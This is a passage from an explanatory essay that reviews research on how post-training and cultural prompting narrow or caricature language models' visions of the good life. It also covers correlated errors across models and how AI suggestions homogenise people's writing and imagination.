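| Individual choice | 50% | 80% | almost 0% | almost 0% |
| Duty to family | 30% | 17% | 0.1% | 2% |
| Religious devotion | 15% | 2% | 4% | 64% |
| *Buen vivir* | 5% | 0.08% | 36% | 98% |

Someone would need about 14 answers for an even chance of seeing *buen vivir* before the training, and about 860 after it. The training did not teach the model that *buen vivir* was a worse life, since all four conceptions were assumed to be equally useful.

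*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that, with such a penalty, every option the old model could produce keeps some probability, and presents this as a guarantee against collapse. But a share of 0.08 percent satisfies the guarantee, and a person who reads 20 answers is unlikely to see an option that rare.

The example also assumes that raters find whole conceptions familiar or unfamiliar. If they instead prefer particular wordings, a less common view can become the more likely answer. Suppose a model spreads the 50 percent for individual choice evenly over 1,000 wordings, and the 5 percent for *buen vivir* evenly over ten stock phrases. Each stock phrase is then ten times as likely as any single wording of the popular view. Cubing the probabilities makes the stock phrases together ten times as likely as all 1,000 wordings combined. This kind of sharpening increases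 the share of stock phrases from any conception, and a common view gains from it only if its individual wordings are common too.

### Do raters have this taste?

To test for the bias, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a collection of answers that people had rated for correctness and overall helpfulness. They compared 6,874 pairs of answers to the same request that had equal correctness ratings. Raters tended to find the more familiar answer more helpful. The estimate of α was 0.57 or 0.65, depending on which of two base models was used to measure familiarity. An answer's chance of being rated more helpful was 17 to 19 percentage points higher when it was one standard deviation more familiar than its rival than when it was one standard deviation less familiar.

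Four other preference datasets showed the same tendency, with a base model giving the winning answer a higher probability than the losing one 54 to 62 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent expected by chance. However, GPT-4 made the judgments in one of these datasets, and the test did not separate familiarity from quality.

Even in HelpSteer, equally correct answers may not be equally useful. Familiar wording is often clearer, and raters are right to reward clarity. The estimates of α also can't give a value for γ, because the researchers fitted them to the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. The power of 3 in the example is therefore only an illustration.

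Models now do much of the judging, and they also seem to prefer predictable text. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites work by Wataoka and colleagues in which models that appeared to prefer their own writing actually preferred text they found easy to predict, whoever wrote it. The paper's own main finding is more reassuring, since post-training made models' writing more predictable but barely increased their preference for predictable writing when they acted as judges.

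### When does the variety disappear?

Typicality bias works through comparisons between answers, so it cannot explain variety lost before those comparisons are made. Zhang and colleagues measured the variety of poems at successive stages in the training of Tulu 3, an open model with 70 billion parameters. Their score, one minus the average similarity of the poems' embeddings, fell from 45.4 percent for the base model to 20.8 percent after supervised fine-tuning and 10.8 percent after DPO. About 70 percent of the loss therefore happened during supervised fine-tuning, when the model was learning to imitate examples.

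The most detailed study of training stages is by Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*. They used Olmo 3, a family of models whose developers publish the training data and a copy of the model after each stage. Three lines start from the same base model:

- Think learns to reason step by step before answering. Its examples come from two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1.
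- Instruct answers directly. It starts from the fine-tuned version of Think and then learns from a broader mix of examples.
- RL-Zero skips the examples and comparisons, and goes straight to reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for answers that meet a set standard.

The researchers gave 13 models 15 kinds of task, collected 16 answers to each request and compared the answers' embeddings. The table shows the average change at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's variety.

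| Line | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93 |

Think lost most of its variety while learning from its two teachers, which left little for DPO to remove. Instruct lost less at first but much more during DPO. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the breadth of the examples affects when the variety disappears, though both lines ended at nearly the same level. They could not isolate the effect of breadth because the two lines also differ in other ways.

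The loss of variety was especially large on questions about values. Think lost 78 percent of its variety on PRISM, a collection of prompts from people in 75 countries. Its answers to the same question still contradicted one another fairly often, but the researchers could not tell whether this reflected different points of view or confusion.

Readers might miss the loss of variety because the wording can become more varied while the meaning becomes less so. In Think's stories, a measure of variety in words and phrases rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while variety in meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Turning off the step-by-step reasoning did not restore the lost variety on most tasks.

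In comparisons judged by another model, Think and Instruct wrote better stories than the base model more than 97 percent of the time. RL-Zero kept nearly all the variety in its stories, but the stories were no better than the base model's.

Other researchers attribute the narrowing to different stages of training. According to *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026), Liu found that supervised fine-tuning preserved variety and DPO reduced it. After DPO, for between 40 and 79 percent of the questions in one test, all of a model's answers to the same question had the same meaning. These findings conflict less than they seem to if the effect of supervised fine-tuning depends on how varied its examples are. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) supports that explanation, since supervised fine-tuning brought models closer to the variety of the target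 data whether they had been too uniform or too varied.

*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that when researchers asked models to choose among options with equal probability, more than 94 percent of calls produced the same option. For some choices, the gap between options exceeded 14 on the logarithmic scale that models use. A gap of 14 means odds of about 1.2 million to one at a temperature of 1 and about 1,100 to one at a temperature of 2. A model may therefore be able to state what share of people hold each of four views and still give the same view nearly every time.

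### Examples set the stance

Imitation also seems to settle many of a model's opinions. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) trained small Llama and Qwen models in *Value Drifts* and tested them during training with 550 questions on 11 topics, including immigration and abortion. GPT-4o classified each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed.

The choice of training examples made a large difference. A Llama model trained on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot, became 38 percentage points more likely to be neutral about immigration, with most of that change occurring in the first tenth of training. The same model became 15 points more likely to support immigration when trained on Alpaca, a collection of model-written examples.

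Preference training usually changed these positions less, because the winning and losing answers in standard collections expressed almost the same values. One method did raise support on climate change by 27 points. When Bhatia and colleagues built pairs of answers with clearly different values, preference training could change the model's positions. Comparing more answers will therefore not add a missing conception of the good to a model if both answers in every pair take the same view of life.

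### Was the lost variety worth having?

Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) argue in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* that little of value disappears when the range of answers narrows. They asked the base and chat versions of Llama 2 open or disputed questions and sampled five answers to each. On the disputed questions, the chat version's answers were more alike, but they were also about 11 times as long. The base model usually answered yes or no, whereas the chat version more often gave both sides, so one long answer could contain what had taken several short ones.

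Lake and colleagues also looked for content in the base model's answers that the chat version had left out. Most of it was unhelpful, including off-topic text and stray computer code. They conclude that the apparent loss of variety comes largely from removing poor answers and combining good ones.

This is a serious objection to any study that counts all variation as valuable. But GPT-4 judged helpfulness, and a post-trained model might underrate unusual opinions for the same reason it seldom expresses them. The experiment also used small models and only English questions, and Lake and colleagues acknowledge that it could not detect views missing from the base model. Their result applies less well to visions of the good life, because an answer that covers each view in a sentence doesn't describe what living by any of them would be like.

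Karouzos and colleagues tested the objection on six kinds of task with answers that software can check, measuring how much of the loss of variety remained when they counted only correct answers. Less than 10 percent remained for one set of programming problems, so nearly all the variety lost there had consisted of mistakes. For mathematics, 57 to 64 percent remained, and for following precise instructions, 83 percent. Both sides of the dispute are therefore partly right. The method cannot settle the question for conceptions of the good, because software cannot check them.

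### Models that learn from other models

Models from rival companies resemble each other partly because they are trained on much of the same public text, and many are also trained on other models' outputs. Bhatia and colleagues trained their models on WildChat conversations with GPT-3.5, which often gave neutral answers, and they think their models probably picked up their neutrality from it. Think was also trained on the outputs of two other models.

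Stock characters can spread by this route too. Many models write stories featuring a lighthouse and someone called Elias. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* describes how Hamilton and Mimno traced the pattern in one open model to 3,053 stories in its post-training data. A few thousand similar descriptions of a good society might have the same effect, although nobody has traced such a case.

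Reward models may also pass on a house style. *One Bias After Another* (2026) suggests that some reward text that sounds like Llama, Qwen or Gemma, because answers from those families are common in public preference data. A company that trained with one of these reward models would push its own model toward its competitors' style without copying any of their answers.

Training models on other models' answers could compound the sharpening. If a second model learned only from the first model's answers and then went through the same preference training, the original shares would be raised to the power 3 × 3 = 9. The four conceptions in the earlier example would then make up about 99 percent, 1 percent, 0.002 percent and one billionth of the answers.

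In practice, developers train models on human text as well as artificial data, which makes a large difference. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) simulated repeated training on filtered artificial data, using simple statistical distributions instead of language models. The smallest group disappeared completely in runs with 100 or 300 samples, and almost completely in runs with 500, when each new batch replaced the old data. It shrank but survived when each new batch was added to the old data.

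## Does asking a model to speak for another culture correct the skew or produce caricature?

When a model's ten visions of flourishing all depend on individual choice, a simple remedy is to tell it to answer as a Jordanian or a Japanese person. This technique, called cultural prompting, often brings a model's survey answers closer to those of people in the named country. It can also produce caricature, a portrayal that exaggerates what distinguishes a group and erases the differences among its members.

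### How far a country's name moves the answers

The best-known test is by Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2024), in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*. They gave five GPT models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, the ten questions behind the Inglehart-Welzel map. They first told each model that it was "an average human being", and then that it was an average human being born and living in a particular country. The test covered 107 countries and territories, with ten wordings of the instruction for every model except GPT-3. The score was the straight-line distance on the map between the model and the country's real population:

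Distance = √(difference on the horizontal axis² + difference on the vertical axis²)

When the instruction named no country, all five models had the usual Western lean. GPT-4o's answers were 0.20 from Finland's and 4.10 from Jordan's. Naming the country reduced GPT-4o's average distance from 2.42 to 1.57, and its distance from Jordan fell to 0.36. The answers moved closer to those of 71 percent of countries with GPT-4o, 78 percent with GPT-4 and 81 percent with GPT-4 Turbo.

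For the remaining countries, the instruction made no difference or made the match worse. When GPT-4o was told to be Finnish, its answers were 2.43 from Finland's, about as far as they had been from the average country's when no country was named. Switzerland and Luxembourg had similar results. Taiwan's distance grew from 2.40 to 3.94, although the model had not been close to it before. GPT-4o may have replaced ordinary answers that already matched those of real Finns with answers it associates with Finns, but the distances alone can't confirm this.

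*LLMs and Cultural Values* (2025) put 63 questions from two international surveys to ten American, European and Chinese models in 11 languages, and collected 332,640 responses. Asking the models to reply as a Turkish person, for example, brought their answers closer to those of people in Turkey than asking the questions in Turkish did. Combining the two methods worked no better than naming the nationality in English. On a scale from collectivism to individualism, the average correlation between the models' scores and the countries' scores was 0.36 when only the language changed, 0.78 when an English prompt named the nationality, and 0.59 with both.

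Whatever the prompt, the models still leaned toward the values of the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan, most strongly on the moral questions that divide countries most. The study measured differences between countries by the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. For the acceptability of homosexuality, it was 0.59 among real populations and 0.29 among the models' imitations of them in English. For abortion, the figures were 0.45 and 0.18. The answers models give as Egyptians and as Dutch people therefore differ much less on these subjects than the answers of real Egyptians and Dutch people.

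### How a better average can hide a worse portrait

Tao and colleagues represent each country by one point, so their distance can't show whether the simulated Jordanians disagree with one another. As with the earlier question about religious services, scores that compare individual answers can even reward a model for leaving disagreement out. Suppose that 60 percent of people in one country, and 40 percent in another, think adult children should live near their parents. A model that always gives the majority answer will be right 60 percent of the time in both countries. A model that answers at random in the true proportions will be right less often:

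0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52 percent

The first model gets the better score, but it portrays two divided countries as unanimous and completely opposed to each other.

Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, found this problem in real data. Sixteen models received short descriptions of World Values Survey respondents from 12 countries and predicted their answers to six questions. The most accurate was a version of Tulu 3 that Ziaei had trained further on other questions from the survey. It predicted 57.9 percent of the answers correctly, but its predictions had only half the spread of the real answers, measured by standard deviation. For Nigeria, the predictions had 11 percent of the real spread, compared with 70 to 87 percent for the WEIRD countries. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 changed only 3.7 percent of the predictions.

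Simply giving each country's most common answer every time would have been right 63.2 percent of the time, better than any of the models. (This comparison is slightly unfair, because it uses the same answers to find the most common one and to test it.)

Chae, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Divergence Preservation*, measured what happens to the differences between countries. For each question, they calculated how far each country's distribution of answers was from the average distribution across countries. They then compared the simulated populations with the real ones:

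Preservation = average divergence among simulated countries / average divergence among real countries

A score of 100 percent means the simulated countries differ as much as the real ones. With cultural prompting, four small open models scored between 184 and 501 percent on questions about values and personality. The score reflects only the size of the differences, so a model could swap two countries' answers and still score 100 percent.

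This exaggeration is compatible with the finding that models playing different nationalities disagree too little about homosexuality and abortion. If nearly everyone in each simulated country gives the same answer, the full distributions can be too far apart even when the averages are too close together. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) reports that models given a country's name moved only part of the way toward its position on the cultural map, and that their answers were much more concentrated than those of real people.

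### Two tests for caricature

Multiple-choice answers can reveal a false consensus, but a vision of the good life is written in free text. In *LLMs and Cultural Values*, one question asked the models to think of an ideal job. Gemini, replying as a Dutch person, described organizing bicycle tours past cheese factories, windmills and tulip fields, with occasional stops for craft beer. Llama, replying as a Russian, began several answers with "Comrade, my answer is".

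*CoMPosT* (Cheng, Piccardi and Yang, 2023) introduces a way to measure caricature in open-ended text. It defines text as caricature when a reader could tell which group the text is meant to portray (individuation) and the group's supposed characteristics crowd out the topic (exaggeration). Individuation alone is harmless, since groups do sometimes hold different views.

The individuation test starts with 100 comments on a topic that the model writes as, for example, "a Hispanic person" and another 100 that it writes as "a person". A simple program is trained on embeddings of 80 percent of the comments to tell the two sets apart, and the score is its accuracy on the remaining 20 percent. A score near 50 percent means that the program can't tell the sets apart, so the text can't be a caricature.

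Measuring exaggeration requires two more kinds of text: comments on the topic by an unspecified person, and comments by a member of the group on no particular topic. The researchers find the words that distinguish these two sets, average the embeddings of the sentences that contain them, and draw an axis from the topic's words to the group's words. They then calculate how closely each set of comments points along this axis, using the cosine similarity described earlier, and rescale the result:

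Exaggeration = (similarity of the tested comments − similarity of the topic-only comments) / (similarity of the group-only comments − similarity of the topic-only comments)

For instance, if the three similarities are 0.18, −0.10 and 0.30 in that order, the tested comments score 0.28 / 0.40 = 0.7. A score of 0 means they read like anyone's comments on the subject, and a score of 1 means they read as if the model had received only the group's name.

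Cheng and colleagues tested GPT-4 with 15 descriptions of people, covering race, gender, age and politics. In simulated posts to an online forum, the model exaggerated most when speaking as nonbinary, Black, Hispanic, Middle Eastern and conservative people. When writing about computers and electronics as a nonbinary person, it mostly discussed identity. Broad topics such as "Health" and "Philosophy and Religion" produced much more caricature than specific questions did. Requests for visions of the good life may also produce caricature, because a prompt like "describe a flourishing society" is very broad. A narrower question, such as how a society should care for people with dementia, might produce less.

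A low score doesn't guarantee a fair portrait. GPT-4's posts as a woman scored low even though some were about enjoying a new vacuum cleaner. The test is also harder to apply to conceptions of the good, because the group and the topic overlap. A Confucian account of a good life should include a lot about parents and ritual, but the test might count those words as exaggeration. Someone has to read the account to see whether those words help explain anything.

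### How outsiders see a group

Models may produce caricatures partly because text that names a group is often written by people outside it. Blind people have little reason to mention blindness when writing about immigration, for example, so much of the text that mentions it may come from sighted people writing about blind people. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, tested this idea with 3,200 participants and 16 American identities, defined by race, gender, age and disability. Some participants answered as themselves, and others imitated a group they did not belong to. Four models from 2023, including GPT-4, wrote 100 answers for each identity and question.

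The researchers then checked whether the models' answers were closer to those of the group's members or to the outsiders' imitations. They did this in six ways for each of the four models, for a total of 24 comparisons per identity. When the question was what it is like to be a member of the group in American society, the models' answers were significantly closer to the outsiders' imitations in 23 comparisons for white people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for nonbinary people. In an answer about immigration, GPT-4 wrote that a person with impaired vision might not be able to see images of crowds at the border.

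The result for white people shows that the problem isn't limited to minorities. Wang and colleagues suggest that white Americans rarely mention their own race, so text that mentions it is often written by others. If the same is true of nationality, it could help explain GPT-4o's trouble with Finland, because Finns writing about their lives seldom say they are Finnish. Nobody has tested this explanation, and the study covered groups within the United States, not national cultures.

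The models' answers were also less varied than the human ones for nearly every identity and measure. When the researchers sorted the answers into five categories, the two GPT models usually covered only three in 100 attempts. The models often wrote that nonbinary people struggle to have their pronouns respected, whereas one participant described using both "he" and "they".

Two remedies helped a little. Replacing "a Black man" with a name such as Darnell Pierre usually brought the answers closer to those of Black participants. Raising GPT-4's temperature added some variety, but at 1.4 the text became incoherent and still covered a narrower range of meanings than the human answers.

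### The same festival in 236 countries

A model can also give every country the same idea of the good life, changing only the local details. Rettberg and Wigers (2025), in *AI-generated stories favour stability over change*, had OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini write 11,800 stories, 50 for each of 236 countries and territories. They asked for "a 1500 word potential Norwegian story", or the equivalent for another nationality.

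Most of the stories had the same plot. The main character lives in a small town or village, or returns to one from the city, and finds that people have lost touch with their traditions. They then organize a festival or another community event, and the place recovers. In a Ghanaian story, the young people are absorbed in their smartphones until the hero teaches everyone the traditional dances. In the Norwegian stories, a young woman with a name like Freya or Astrid meets a forest spirit near a fjord, and 20 of the 50 are titled "The Whispering Pines". Israeli and Palestinian stories are full of olive trees. Some Indian heroes want to leave home for an education, but many of them come back.

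Rettberg and Wigers compare the Norwegian plot with the country's best-known folktales, in which the hero Askeladden leaves home, outwits his opponents, and wins the princess and half the kingdom. He never considers returning to his village or organizing a festival there. The generated plot looks much more like that of an American Hallmark Channel film.

The study has no matching set of human-written stories, and the researchers closely read the model's stories for only a few countries. They also used one small model and a very short prompt. But 50 stories per country are enough to show that the repetition wasn't an accident of a few samples.

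The plot implies that people flourish by belonging to a small community and keeping up its traditions, which is far from the secular individualism of most models' survey answers. Naming a country can therefore remove the usual Western lean, but visions from different countries could still all recommend the same life and differ only in details such as trees, names and food.

### An ubuntu vision, in costume

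McKenna and Tshuma (2026), in *Insidious by Design*, describe a related pattern in South Africa. They gave ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Copilot four questions about development and the openings of stories about characters with names from different communities, and analysed 112 outputs. A character called Nompilo Tshuma tended to live in a poor area, supported by her family's sacrifices. A character with the Afrikaner name Schalk had a plan, a bursary and an engineering society to join.

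It would be possible to see Nompilo's devotion to her family as respect for ubuntu. McKenna and Tshuma reject that reading. They argue that the models view African social life from an individualist standpoint, which makes communal ties look like either a deficiency or a charming custom. Their study is small and they present it as exploratory, but the distinction they draw is useful. Consider this invented vision of 2100:

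> The village wakes to the sound of drums. Beneath the old baobab, the elders settle the day's quarrels and remind the young that a person is a person through other persons. Nobody eats alone, and the harvest belongs to all.

The proverb is genuine, and nothing in the scene is offensive. But a reader couldn't learn from the scene that Metz and van Niekerk disagree about the role of harmony. The village setting also doesn't address Matolino and Kwindingwi's objection that ubuntu suits only small, close-knit communities, and if anything seems to confirm it.

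A writer who took ubuntu seriously as a view of the good life might set the vision in Johannesburg, among people who change jobs and neighbourhoods every few years. The writer would have to decide whether strangers can share a way of life, and whether a company may dismiss workers it no longer needs. A woman who prefers to live alone would also be a hard case. A follower of Metz might ask whether she is failing to share a life with others, and a follower of van Niekerk might ask what solitude does to her own humanity.

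The reasons matter because different conceptions can recommend the same action. The *State of AI Ethics Report* (2022) summarizes a talk in which Metz compared ubuntu with utilitarian and Kantian ethics. On the ubuntu view, you should save your mother rather than a stranger because of your long-standing communal tie with her. Many people who have never heard of ubuntu would save their mothers too, so you can't tell from the rescue alone which conception is behind it.

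Four questions help to distinguish a conception of the good from a costume:

| Question | The village scene | A fuller ubuntu vision |
|---|---|---|
| Does it contain reasons? | A proverb | An argument for why harmony matters |
| Does it contain internal disputes? | Everyone accepts the elders' rulings | Disagreement over whether harmony is the aim or the means |
| Does it contain costs? | Nobody gives anything up | Less privacy, and a harder time for people who want to leave |
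| Does it contain modern institutions? | Elders and a shared harvest | Courts, hospitals, employers and large cities |

The last question needs care because some people sincerely want a life without large cities or employers. Their vision can still pass if it explains how they would treat a serious illness or deal with a powerful neighbour. The checklist also favours traditions with written arguments over those that people pass on through ritual and practice. A capable model that has seen the four questions can add a paragraph for each, so a reader who knows the tradition still needs to check any vision that passes.

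The same questions apply to visions of a high-tech West. A city of artists and fusion plants is also a caricature if everyone in it is free to choose, nobody is lonely and no one disagrees about what freedom requires.

### Would newer models, local languages or more detail help?

Most of these tests used models that are now old, so newer ones might do better. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) tested GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which are more recent though no longer the latest. The models estimated how acceptable people in 90 societies find 150 everyday scenarios (15 behaviours in each of ten situations). More than 25,000 people had rated the same scenarios.

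The models' estimates varied between societies only 43 to 49 percent as much as the real ratings did. The models were also poor at identifying which societies were stricter, and for the average scenario their estimates correlated with the real ratings at between 0.23 and 0.33. They did much better on kissing and flirting than on talking or reading a newspaper. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people write more openly about cultural differences over vulgar behaviour. If so, models may mainly learn the differences that people remark on, which would also favour drums and windmills over less visible parts of a culture.

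Cultural prompting also has uneven effects on broader values. *The American Ghost in the Machine* (2025) measured how far models' values were from those of several countries before and after such prompting. When told to be Japanese, the Chinese model DeepSeek V3.1 cut its distance from Japan from 252 to 98 on the study's scale, while GPT-5's distance fell only from 255 to 253. When told to be Iranian, GPT-5 came no closer to Iran, but its distance from China fell from 237 to 84.

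Prompts in local languages slightly improved the answers of the models Eriksson and colleagues tested. In a smaller test with 16 societies and 30 scenarios, the average correlation rose by 0.04 to 0.12, but the models still underestimated the differences between societies. Changing the prompt language also can't distinguish between countries that share a language. Algerians and Saudis answered the same Arabic questionnaire differently, and none of the four models reproduced the difference in either English or Arabic.

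Adding personal detail is a more promising idea, since a model given someone's age, work, beliefs and habits has less need to rely on a national stereotype. Chae and colleagues gave each simulated person a long list of such attributes. This method usually came closest to the real answers on standard accuracy measures, but it understated the differences between countries instead of exaggerating them. The simulated countries differed by only 14 to 59 percent as much as the real ones. The design may partly explain this, because the researchers drew the attributes from the same list for every country, so a simulated Kenyan was no more likely to be religious than a simulated German.

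Ziaei's descriptions came from real respondents and included their religion, trust in others and attitude to tradition, yet the most accurate model still reproduced only half the spread in their answers. Interviews seem to work better. In a study Ziaei cites, Park and colleagues built simulated people from two-hour interviews, and the simulations matched the participants' answers to an American survey 85 percent as well as the participants matched their own answers two weeks later. That accuracy came from what the participants had told the interviewers, and a researcher who could interview a Kenyan farmer for two hours could also ask her directly what a good life would be.

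## What is lost if the visions on offer converge?

If 25 models from rival companies all describe much the same good society, perhaps they are right about it. People usually gain confidence when many advisers agree, and language models have learned from more writing about the good life than any philosopher could read. If the models are right, a list of ten similar visions may leave out only worse ones.

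### How many opinions are 25 models worth?

Agreement is good evidence only if the advisers reached their views independently. Twenty-five newspapers that print the same agency report give their readers one report. Most cases are less extreme, and statisticians have a formula for them. Suppose *n* advisers make errors of the same typical size, with variance σ², and any two advisers' errors have a correlation of ρ. The average of their answers then has an error with this variance:

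Variance = σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

For *m* fully independent advisers, the variance would be σ² / m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent advisers who would be equally informative:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With 25 models and a correlation of 0.6, this is 25 / 15.4, or about 1.6. Adding more models barely helps, because *m* can never exceed 1/ρ:

| Correlation of errors | 9 models count as | 25 models count as | 1,000 models count as |
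|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 25 | 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 5.0 | 7.4 | 9.9 |
| 0.39 | 2.2 | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.7 |

Nobody has measured the correlation for conceptions of the good, so 0.6 is only an illustration. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the correlation between models' errors on a simpler task. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. An answer counted as an error if it differed from the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation was 0.39, which made the nine models equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1 percent of the time, compared with about 0.02 percent if their errors had been independent. By a rough estimate, panels of people were twice as independent as the models.

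Choosing models from different companies didn't prevent shared errors. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had the most similar errors of any pair, with a correlation of 0.60. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) also found that pairing models from different families hardly reduced how often both accepted the same false claim.

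The formula can even overstate how much averaging helps. Correlation measures whether errors rise and fall together from one question to the next. If every model were too secular by the same amount on every question, the correlation would be no higher, and averaging the answers would not remove the secular lean.

### When is agreement a good sign?

Two well-informed advisers will often agree because both are right. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) therefore compares models' answers only on questions that both models in a pair got wrong. In one dataset, where 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, whereas random errors would have matched only a third of the time. This is a rate of agreement, so it can't replace ρ in the formula. More accurate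 models had more mistakes in common, even when they came from different companies. Some of the overlap may come from the questions, since one wrong option is often more tempting than the others and might attract independent test-takers too.

Conceptions of the good can't be checked against an answer key, but other checks can help. Agreement between models means more if it holds when the training text changes. Agreement on religion apparently doesn't, because Talkie, the model trained only on text from before 1931, rated God as extremely important. Agreement also means more if it holds up under rewording and serious objections, and if people who began with a different view still find the models' reasons good.

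Human traditions provide a further check on what models agree about. Confucians, Buddhists, Muslims and Aristotelians developed their views in very different circumstances, though with some contact, and they all value kindness. If models agree that a good society is kind, they are probably reflecting a sound shared judgment. If they agree that a good life must be freely chosen, their agreement is weaker evidence, because many traditions give choice less importance and the models learned from much of the same text.

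Something could be lost even if the visions converged on the right answer. In *On Liberty* (1859), the philosopher John Stuart Mill argued that people who never hear a true opinion seriously contested come to hold it as a prejudice, with little grasp of the reasons for it. He also thought that people differ too much for one way of life to suit them all.

### What people can imagine wanting

A more recent argument, made in *Aspirational Affordances of AI* (Fazelpour and Magnani, 2025), concerns imagination. It starts from the psychological idea of an affordance, a possibility for action that something offers a particular person. A staircase affords climbing to most people but not to someone in a wheelchair. By analogy, an aspirational affordance is the way shared stories, images and concepts make some futures easier to imagine and pursue than others. People consider only a few possibilities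 at a time, and the more often they encounter one, the more easily it comes to mind and the more likely it seems. The effect depends on the person, so an advertisement for a college may inspire one student and mean nothing to another who can't pay the fees.

Books and films have always had this influence, but Fazelpour and Magnani give three reasons why AI's may differ:

- Chatbots adapt their answers to each user in private, so other people have less chance to criticize the ideals in them than those in a television show.
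- Writers, advertisers and film-makers also use AI, so its habits can reach people who never open a chatbot.
- A few companies control the main systems, so an arbitrary habit in one system can spread widely with few alternatives to correct it.

Privacy could also have the opposite effect. Unlike a film's viewer, a chatbot's user can ask for a different future if they dislike the one they're given, provided they realize that something is missing.

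Fazelpour and Magnani call it an aspirational harm when AI distorts or diminishes these shared resources and leaves people less able to imagine possibilities that matter to them. This can happen without any insult or unfair treatment. In their hypothetical example, a careers system encourages girls to enter science by showing them successful women, all of whom are resilient and thrive among men. The portraits are flattering, but a girl with a different temperament might conclude that science isn't for her.

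Fazelpour and Magnani's best-known example concerns Iran, where schoolgirls joined the "Woman, Life, Freedom" protests of 2022 against compulsory headscarves and other restrictions. They asked OpenAI's image generator DALL-E, through ChatGPT, for pictures of Iranian girls in front of their school in 2040. The pictures had drones, holographic tablets and environmentally friendly buildings, but social and political life looked much as it does now. The system had first expanded the short request into longer descriptions, one of which kept the headscarves and added new technology to them, giving the girls "hijabs featuring interactive displays".

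Fazelpour and Magnani describe this as an informal test and don't claim to know the cause, which could be the training data, cautious safety rules or the way the system expands requests. The request also mentioned only girls, so the absence of boys is weak evidence that schools would still be segregated. A picture also can't show whether the law still requires a headscarf. But the pictures left out the changes that many protesters wanted, just as the post-trained models' answers on climate change favoured technology over social and political reform.

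The example does not show that the pictures harmed anyone's aspirations. The schoolgirls had imagined a different life without help from DALL-E, under a government that punished them for saying so. If generated images narrow people's hopes, the effect is probably greater among younger children or people who have not thought much about the subject. In *The Politics of Homogeneity*, Peter extends the worry to whole societies, arguing that similar models direct attention and investment toward a few futures, but this argument is also theoretical.

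### Discussing the future with generated images

*Negotiating Future Visions with AI-Generated Images in Cooperative Design Workshops* (Kubota, Maruya and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop at a Japanese science museum that offers a closer look at how this might happen. The researchers recorded 31 people, from schoolchildren to people over 60, as they imagined future cities in eight small groups. Over two to four rounds, facilitators turned each group's ideas into an AI-generated image, and the group discussed it.

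The groups developed the look and layout of their cities in detail, but they paid less sustained attention to what things were for, when people would use them and what infrastructure they would need. Some concerns disappeared from the discussion although nobody had rejected them, and participants didn't always notice. The half-hour time limit or hand-drawn sketches might have had the same effect, and the study had no comparison groups working without AI images. Still, it suggests how a vision of the good life could lose the parts that are hard to draw, such as a duty to one's parents.

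### What happens to people's writing

Controlled experiments provide better evidence about writing. For *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2024), Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha recruited 60 people in India and 58 in the United States. Each wrote four short texts in English, one each about a favourite food, public figure and festival, and one requesting leave from work. Some wrote alone, while others received suggestions from GPT-4o as they typed.

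The average embedding similarity between Indian and American texts was 0.48 without AI and 0.54 with it, a difference of 0.44 standard deviations, which is usually considered small to medium. To measure the shift in each direction, the researchers compared texts written with AI in one country with texts written without it in the other. The AI suggestions brought Indian texts 0.22 standard deviations closer to American texts written without AI, and American texts 0.12 closer to Indian texts written without it. A simple program correctly identified the writer's country 90.6 percent of the time without AI and 83.5 percent with it.

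The content also changed in ways that matter for conceptions of the good. One Indian participant who wrote about Diwali without AI described worshipping the goddess Laxmi with family and honouring cows. Another, who used the AI suggestions, described family gatherings, new clothes and gifts at a time of "happiness and warmth". Both descriptions are fair, but the second could also apply to Christmas. It presents a devotional practice as a pleasant occasion, similar to the undemanding spirituality in Lantta's AI-written futures.

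The study compared different writers with and without AI, though, and did not find a clear change in what people preferred. GPT-4o always suggested Christmas first as a festival, yet 12.5 percent of Indian participants chose it without AI and 13.9 percent with it. The share who wrote about an Indian public figure was 54 percent without AI and 44 percent with it, but the groups had only 24 and 36 people, so chance could easily explain the difference. About half the text in the Indian participants' AI-assisted essays came directly from GPT-4o, so some of the convergence reflects the model's sentences. The researchers did not test how people wrote afterwards without help.

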